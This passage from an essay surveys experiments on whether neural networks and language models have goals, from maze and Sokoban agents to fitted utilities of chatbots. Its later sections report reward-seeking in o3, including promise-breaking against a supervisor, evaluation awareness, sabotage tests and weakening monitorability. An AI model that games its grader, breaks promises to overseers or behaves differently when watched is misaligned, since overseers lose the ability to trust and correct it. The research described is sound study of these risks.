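About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers. In 11 of them, high numbers mark the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced these 11 grids with ones recorded in other mazes. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

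The researchers also raised just one of the 32,768 numbers, at a position they chose. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, but it was harder to steer to places far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese steered the network more effectively than editing all 11 grids did, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

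Editing the maze network's cheese signal resembles using a laser on the fruit fly's goal cells, but it is weaker evidence of a goal. The fly's goal signal didn't move when its compass signal did, so it wasn't just tracking what the fly saw. The maze network's signal follows the cheese, and editing it may only create a false belief about where the cheese is. Subtracting it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese.

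But adding cheese signal did not make the network more likely to go to the cheese. The researchers also constructed a signal for the top right corner. Adding it drew the network there, but subtracting it did not keep the network away. If these signals simply measured how much the network valued each destination, we would expect both adding and subtracting them to change where it went.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

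In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck and the puzzle may become unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, with no built-in search procedure or model of the game. They asked whether the network plans, meaning that it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts accordingly.

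For each square, the researchers used the network's activity to predict whether the player would step there later and from which side, and they made similar predictions for the boxes. These predictions were much more accurate than ones made from the board alone, and together they usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets. When the network had to wait five steps before its first move, the predicted routes became more accurate during those steps.

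Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short and a long route to the same solution. The network normally took the short one. They changed its activity to mark the squares on the short route as ones it would never use, and the start of the long route as the way to go. When they made these changes in the last layer, the network solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of trials where the choice was the player's route, and in 80.6% where it was a box's route. Random changes of about the same size had this effect in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials.

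The network still solved the puzzle after the edits changed its plan. The goal of getting the boxes onto the targets describes its behavior on both routes, while a list of moves would need a new entry for the detour. The experiment shows that the network acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is less direct and consists mostly of examples in which it abandoned a blocked or inferior route. The edits also did not change the targets, so they altered how the network reached its goal but not the goal.

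Editing a network doesn't always change what it does. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports 456 attempts to change a language model's move on a grid by replacing activity in a single layer, none of which changed the move.

### A classifier for goal-directed networks

Finding a goal signal by hand is slow work, so it would be useful to have a program that recognised goal-directed networks in general. Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera tried to build one in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They generated policies in three ways: by choosing actions at random, by finding a nearly optimal policy for a random reward function, and by doing the same for a sparse reward function, which gives significant reward in only a few situations. One version of their measure is

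G = probability of the policy under random rewards / probability of the policy under random actions.

If both kinds of policy are equally common, and a classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a reward function, then G is p/(1 − p). A policy with p = 0.8 has G = 4.

In small artificial worlds with ten places and four actions, the most useful clue was whether the policy ever stayed in the same place. A random policy does so in at least a quarter of places on average, because every place has at least one action that doesn't lead to another place. A policy that pursues reward gains little by staying where there is none. But a policy that went in circles would never stay in the same place either, so this clue can't identify a goal by itself.

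Xu and Rivera also trained versions of the language model Llama 2 on mathematics problems. Some versions learned from every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text, and others from a single token chosen at random. A classifier could tell the two kinds apart from their internal activity, even on a different set of problems. This doesn't show that sparser feedback made the models more goal-directed, which Xu and Rivera assumed by analogy with sparse rewards.

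Rajcic and Søgaard object that networks can pursue the same goal through very different internal arrangements. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and used a classifier to predict from the weights which task each network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, so they conclude that goals are not directly encoded in networks.

That conclusion is too strong, because the weights determine everything these networks do, and anyone could identify the task by running a network on a few examples. The classifier may have failed because of the form in which it received the weights. For instance, a layer of ten interchangeable units can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders without changing the network's behaviour. The objection is more convincing against a single classifier meant for all networks than against studying one network closely, as Mini and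 colleagues did.

Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that a goal can depend partly on the surroundings. A mouse may look for something yellow and find cheese only because the yellow things around it are cheese. The network that preferred the yellow gem to the red line is similar. Its activity might reveal that it was following yellow, but an observer would also have to know which yellow objects it would meet.

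### What experimenters can do with a network but not with a rat

Adams had to use different rats for short and long training, and Katzen and colleagues could test each worm only once. Testing does not change a frozen network without memory, so Brown and Young could run each of their 108 networks through 27,600 mazes, nearly three million runs in all, without satiety or fatigue affecting the results. They also made eight copies of each of 12 trained networks and trained each copy on a different second goal. Apart from chance, any differences between copies of the same network had to come from this second stage of training.

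Experimenters can also record every number in a network and return the network to an earlier state. This let Mini and colleagues compare the same network on the same square of the same maze, with and without cheese, whereas a rat would already have seen the maze by the second trial. But experimenters still have to work out which numbers matter. Mini and colleagues found the 11 cheese grids by looking at pictures of the network's activity, and they know that they missed other parts of the mechanism.

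Outcome devaluation is still easier with a rat, because the frozen networks in these games had no appetite to satisfy.

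## Language models and the agents built from them

A language model is a network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next token by giving every possible token a probability. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Companies train the network further, partly by reinforcement learning, to reply as a helpful assistant. They may also connect it to tools, so that some of what it writes runs as commands on a computer. Unlike the game networks, a language model can be told in text that a reward has lost its value, so an experimenter can at least try outcome devaluation on it.

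### Three candidates for the system

Someone who says that "the model" has a goal could mean the network, the character whose words the network produces, or the agent, which is the network together with its instructions, tools and record of the work so far. These three can have different goals.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, began some prompts to the language model Llama 3.3 with a line such as "You are Joe Biden", then asked which of two outcomes it would prefer. They calculated utilities for each politician from the answers. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those of Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13, although the network's weights were the same throughout. The useful utility functions here describe the characters. A utility function for the network alone would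 have to cover all these politicians at once, and the obvious candidate, "continue the text in the way training made likely", fits anything the network writes.

An agent's goal comes mostly from its instructions, but its history can change that goal. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) describes simulations in which agents had to switch between goals. The longer an agent worked on a temporary goal, the further its final stated goal drifted from the assigned one, usually towards a mixture of the two. Its actions generally shifted in the same direction. To predict such an agent, an observer needs to know its history as well as its weights and instructions.

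### Fitting utilities to forced choices

In most of their experiments, Mazeika and colleagues left the usual assistant character in place. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". Each question offered two outcomes and asked for only "A" or "B" in reply. They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average:

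probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)).

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² measures how much its utility varies, and Φ converts the result to a probability using the bell curve. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and each σ² is 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

Across 23 language models, this formula predicted choices better as the models got larger. Preference cycles also became rarer, making up less than 1% of the sampled triples for the largest models. Larger models valued a gamble at closer to the average utility of its prizes. When asked a question without a list of options, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

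It helps to know how choosers without values would have done.

| Chooser | Triples that form a cycle | Choices a utility function predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 25% | 50% |
| Always answers "A" | 25% | 50% |
| Picks the outcome that comes first in the alphabet | 0% | 100% |

Averaging over both orders makes a chooser that always answers "A" look like one that chooses at random. The models were clearly not choosing at random, but any rule that gives each outcome one number, for whatever reason, will avoid cyclic preferences. The gambles exclude a rule as arbitrary as alphabetical order, since a gamble's first letter has nothing to do with its prizes.

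Mazeika and colleagues' results could reflect imitation. People write more warmly about curing a child than about receiving a parrot, and a network that reproduced those attitudes would rank the outcomes sensibly. A larger network would reproduce them better, which could account for the trend with scale. The researchers also found that larger models had more similar utilities, and they suspect that overlapping training text is the reason. An imitated ranking still predicts choices, but the possibility of imitation makes the scale trend weaker evidence that models are developing goals of their own.

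The fitted utilities can also conflict with what a model says about its preferences. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered as if one Japanese life were worth about ten American ones, but it may deny any such preference when asked directly. An observer could attribute either answer to the assistant, and needs a reason to choose one over the other.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that one-token answers have a utility function automatically. The network gives each label a raw score s, and the probability of answering "A" is

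e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B)).

For any single question, the scores serve as utilities, much as Shah's function fits any policy. They are informative only if an option keeps its score when the other options change. In this study, the models were coherent about economic content, but adding an option that was clearly worse than another routinely changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. Adding a third smell had a similar effect on some of the worms.

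### Choices that no single ranking explains

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven models on every pair from four lists of 50 items, asking them to pick the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger city or the isotope with the longer half-life. Suppose a model chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. If its choices come from a single ranking plus independent noise, it should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. This condition is stricter than forbidding cycles, since a rate of 65% would violate it without creating a cycle.

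In one case, a small OpenAI model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. For every model and list, Chawla and colleagues found larger violations of transitivity than a single noisy ranking could explain, even when they kept the wording and order of the question fixed.

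They suggest that a model picks one of several rankings at random for each answer. Each ranking can be consistent even if their average forms a cycle, as could happen with three worms that have different tastes. Their method found the equivalent of 4.9 rankings in DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about the runaway car, 2.6 in people's answers, and one in Gemma 4 31B's. The method became less reliable at five rankings in tests on simulated data, so the highest figures are rough.

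Finding several rankings in a model's answers doesn't prove that it has several sets of values. The method also found 4.9 rankings in one model's comparisons of city populations and 4.5 in another's comparisons of half-lives, where only one ranking is correct. Those extra rankings seem more likely to come from patchy knowledge, and a similarly mundane cause may explain some of the moral rankings. A mixture of rankings also doesn't explain everything, because Gemma's answers about the runaway car broke the rule too.

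In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) changed the outcomes themselves. For each of 100 statements from Mazeika and colleagues, they wrote six more versions, ranging from much worse to much better. For instance, a park that opens one day a year could become one that opens every weekend or every day. They compared all seven versions with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers the weekend park to some other outcome, it should also prefer the daily park to that outcome, so it should never pick the park less often as the park improves.

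| Chooser | Curves that never fall |
|---|---|
| Flips a coin | About 0.2% |
| Always answers "A" | 100% |
| GLM-4.5 before training as an assistant | 10.1% |
| GLM-4.5 afterwards, without reasoning | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, mini and standard, without reasoning | 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3% |
| The same three, with reasoning | 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 80.1% |

(The rows for the coin and for "A" are calculations, and the others are Ajayi and colleagues' results.) The average over the 16 model versions was 59.5%, with no clear trend by model size. Yet the models ranked the seven versions of the park correctly 97% of the time when comparing them directly. They recognised the better park, but did not always choose it more often than a worse one when the alternative was something else.

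One weakness of the test is that a chooser that ignores the statements and always answers "A" gets a perfect score, because its curve is flat and never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but its curves were notably flat on average, and fewer of them showed a detectable rising trend than any other model's. Some of its success may therefore come from not responding to the improvements.

GLM-4.5 before its assistant training is the closest system here to a pure imitator of text. Its low score exaggerates the difference because Ajayi and colleagues took its preferences from exact probabilities, so even a tiny dip counted as a fall. A rising trend was detectable in 87% of its curves. Much of the sensitivity to better and worse outcomes was therefore present before assistant training.

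*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) applies a similar check to prices. If a model values a bicycle at $300 and a desk at $120, the compensation it states for accepting the desk instead of the bicycle should be $180. The models' figures were not consistent in this way.

### Preferred rewards that don't improve the work

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven language models work harder for outcomes they prefer, as a rat works harder for food it likes. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices among religions, animal species, countries and policies, and these utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition. If a model's essay won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three other language models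 compared the two essays without knowing which reward went with each.

| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked reward or low-ranked reward | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful result of winning or no stated result | 40.5% |

The 51.2% in the first row is no evidence that the preferred outcomes motivated the models, because a writer that ignored the rewards would score 50%. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. The last row also shows that a stated consequence can affect the work, although Zhou and Ackerman chose consequences that the models had probably been trained to avoid.

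This counts against the idea that a single scale of value guides both the models' choices and their effort. Rats showed a similar gap when their dislike of a food affected their visits to the tray but not their lever pressing. The models might not have believed in the sponsor, but if so, their choices between imaginary outcomes are also poor evidence of what they would do when an outcome is real. For now, the fitted utilities predict answers to questions like the ones used to fit them, but we can't assume that they predict how hard a model will work.

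### How much of its ability a model uses

A model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't try. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these by measuring a model's skills one at a time and then seeing whether it used them in a larger task. Their measure is

(actual result − random result) / (best result its skills allow − random result).

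In one task, the model had to choose two blocks from a set of three, four or five and build the tallest possible tower. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A measurement was typically wrong by about 10%, but the model could take any number of measurements. Averaging 16 measurements of a 10-centimetre block reduces the typical error from 1 centimetre to a quarter of a centimetre. In a separate task, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues used its errors in that task to simulate the towers it would build if it measured just as carefully in the tower task.

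Suppose that random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated ones 17 and the model's actual ones 16.4. The model then scores (16.4 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.7. A random chooser scores 0 by definition, and a clumsy model that uses all its ability scores 1. For Rajcic and Søgaard's stone that craves cheese, the formula gives 0/0, which seems right, since the stone has no ability to use or waste.

The eight models, all from early 2025 or before, took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task. Most then chose worse blocks than they could have. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and built its tower without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the maximum score. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, so the score seems to capture something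 about the model and not just the task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, though not to the level its skills allowed.

A model may score low for reasons other than a weak goal. Everitt and colleagues note that companies may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early could be giving up some accuracy to keep its answer short. Honeybees may make a similar trade when they leave flowers before their crops are full, giving up nectar to save the energy of carrying it. An experimenter could test this in a model by changing how much length matters and checking whether the number of measurements changes too.

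Everitt and colleagues also borrowed a test of persistence. The model had to build a 15-block tower that kept falling down, and it could give up or start again. Persistence was one of the old signs of purpose in torpedoes, but a language model will also look persistent if it repeats itself because its own earlier text makes repetition likely. In tasks that call for the same output repeatedly, weaker models sometimes got stuck in a loop.

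*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that an agent navigating a grid coped with layout changes that left the task equally hard, but that irrelevant objects resembling goals affected its behaviour. Assuming that the agent was trying to reach the goal therefore predicted its behaviour well only when no other object resembled a goal.

### Teaching copies of a model opposite beliefs

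During reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores a language model's answers. If the grader rewards what users and developers want, a model that tries to please the grader behaves the same as one that tries to help them. Researchers separated two such goals in CoinRun by moving the coin. A grader's approval can't be moved that way, so in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed the models' beliefs about what the grader would approve of.

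Researchers trained two copies of a model on different documents, then had both write code. One copy trained on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals from a world in which the grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The documents described only these preferences, never how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

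The opposition between grader and users was essential. In early trials with documents about only one party, models inferred that the others probably wanted the same. A model might then adopt the grader's style in order to help the user. With the preferences opposed, the measure is

rate of a style when the grader wants it and users don't − rate when users want it and the grader doesn't.

A model that chose its style at random would score 0, and so would one that copied whatever the documents mentioned, because both sets of documents mention both styles about equally. A positive score means that the model tends to choose the style the grader favors.

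Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 kinds of coding task, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional EU laws. Scores changed little for conflicts that didn't involve the grader. Those scores should also have risen if the later versions had only become better at absorbing documents.

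The largest effect concerned honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed it to finish the job.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Broke the promise in 40% of runs | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The single description "it does what it believes the grader rewards" covers quotation marks, ways of writing loops, and broken promises. A device description would need a separate entry for each and would have to change whenever the documents changed.

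The method worked on most models for which the right answer was known beforehand. Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of an open OpenAI model, one each to please the grader, the users and the leadership, and the method usually identified the right party. The copy trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests, possibly because that training had not fully worked. In another check, the original open model favoured the grader by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 after training that taught it to cheat on coding tests. For another company's model, the figure rose only from 2 to 15.

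The o3 trend comes from a single training run, though. The documents may also have changed the copies in unintended ways, and the models did not always recall the new beliefs while working.

### How this compares with a devalued reward

The experiment has most of the parts of outcome devaluation, but it changes something different.

| Step | Rats | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Pressing a lever earns food | Certain answers earn a high score |
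| Rival descriptions | Habit, or pressing for the food | Serving users and developers, or pleasing the grader |
| Change | The food becomes disgusting | The grader appears to reward something else |
| Comparison | Rats that dislike a different food | A copy with the opposite beliefs |
| Test | Lever without food | New tasks without training |
| Sign of the goal | Less pressing | A switch to what the grader now rewards |

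Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed would earn approval without changing the value of approval. In Heyes and Dickinson's terms, they changed the belief, while devaluation changes the desire. Testing the desire would require making the grader's approval worthless, perhaps by teaching a model that scores no longer have consequences. This might also distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid modification. Højmark and colleagues deliberately include both in their definition.

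*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes how to run a devaluation test on a language-model agent. The agent first learns from experience which responses lead to which outcomes. The experimenter then either tells it that one outcome is now worthless, or sets that outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase without telling it. Telling the agent is easier, but a model that merely follows hints would pass. The second method is closer to letting a rat taste the food again, because the agent has to connect what it learned in the two phases. The agent also needs some record of both phases, which the CoinRun network lacked.

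### What changes when the subject has read the textbook

Unlike a rat, a language model may well have been trained on Adams and Dickinson's work, along with many stories in which a sensible person stops working for a worthless prize, so it can give the right answer in a devaluation test by continuing a familiar story.

*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes a test in which a model gets no help from what it has read. The model explores a maze with tiles called Gold and Mold. After each move, the experimenter adds a pattern to the network's internal activity that, on one hypothesis, represents things going well or badly. If the pattern works like a reward, the model should get better at the maze and stay better after the experimenter stops adding it. The experimenter then reverses the pattern, so that Mold is paired with the good signal. A model that relied on what people write about gold would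 keep looking for Gold, while one that learned from the signal should switch to Mold.

Language models may also recognise that they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term "evaluation awareness" for models that notice this and change their behaviour as a result. Højmark and colleagues give an example from an earlier version of their experiment, in which the prompt stated what the grader and the users wanted. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the contrast between the two as a test and wrote the code that users preferred. This could have been loyalty to users, but it could equally have been an attempt to please whoever was marking the test. The researchers changed models' beliefs through training documents partly to avoid this problem, but they are unsure whether that will keep working, since a more capable model might notice the change.

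A model may suspect that it is being tested or graded without saying so. Højmark and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic in which a monitor of internal activity detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models, acting as simulated research assistants, would sabotage safety research, and studied how well the models could tell a test from real use. In December, AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

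Good behaviour in a test fits at least two utility functions, one that assigns value to the behaviour and one that assigns value to passing the test. More tests of the same kind won't distinguish them. An experimenter has to change how strongly the model suspects it is being tested, for example by making the test look more like ordinary work, and see whether the behaviour changes too.

It is also harder to say what counts as success for a language model, because it has no bodily needs. A hungry rat probably wants food, and researchers can check whether it still does by offering it some. For a language model, success might mean a high score, a satisfied user, a finished task or a plausible continuation of the text. Everitt and colleagues had to choose a goal and used the one stated in the prompt, so their measure doesn't cover any other. Without something like hunger, researchers can't raise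 or lower a model's need for a reward and then check separately that they have done so. They can ask the model whether the grader's preferences have changed, but a model can recall a fact when asked and still not use it in its work.

### Agents or actors

Philosophers disagree about whether any of this amounts to agency. Patrick Butlin argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning can be agents in a minimal sense, because they learn to produce outputs for the sake of their consequences. He adds that a system that also uses a model of its surroundings to look ahead can act for reasons. His best argument is that psychologists explain animal agency in much the same way, so denying that a machine that learns this way is an agent needs further justification.

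On this view, a network that has only learned to predict text is a poor candidate, because its predictions during training did not affect what text came next. Reinforcement learning makes it a better candidate, and the late version of o3 fits that idea well. However, o3's weights are frozen when people use it, so by Kenton and colleagues' definition it is an agent only if it can adapt within a single conversation or task.

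Leonard Dung scores a system separately on how goal-directed and autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it plans, and whether it acts for reasons, rather than simply classifying it as an agent or not. This profile suits language models because connecting one to a computer greatly increases its effect on the world without changing its weights. It also makes some disputes unnecessary, since people can agree on a system's profile while disagreeing about whether to call it an agent. But the profile doesn't identify the system's goal. The early and late versions of o3 might have fairly similar profiles and still behave very differently towards a supervisor.

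Critics reply that a language model only plays a part. Murray Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which a chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it. If the player regenerates the chatbot's final answer, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers. The chatbot was playing someone with an object in mind, without having settled on one as a person would. It could likewise lack the desires it professes, and the simulated politicians show that one network can easily play characters with opposite desires. Everitt and colleagues themselves allow that language models may not be best understood as agents.

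This is a strong argument against treating what a chatbot says about itself as a report of a lasting goal, but it is less convincing as an argument against using a goal to predict what the chatbot will do. If an agent with access to a bank account plays a thief, the theft is real even though the thief is a role, and "it wants the money" may be the best guide to its next transfer. The goal then belongs to the character, and the prediction holds for as long as the agent plays that character. The contrastive experiment could help show whether a goal belongs to the character or to the network. Researchers could have the late version of o3 play several characters. The habit of siding with the grader would belong to the network if all of them showed it, and to the usual assistant character if only that one did.
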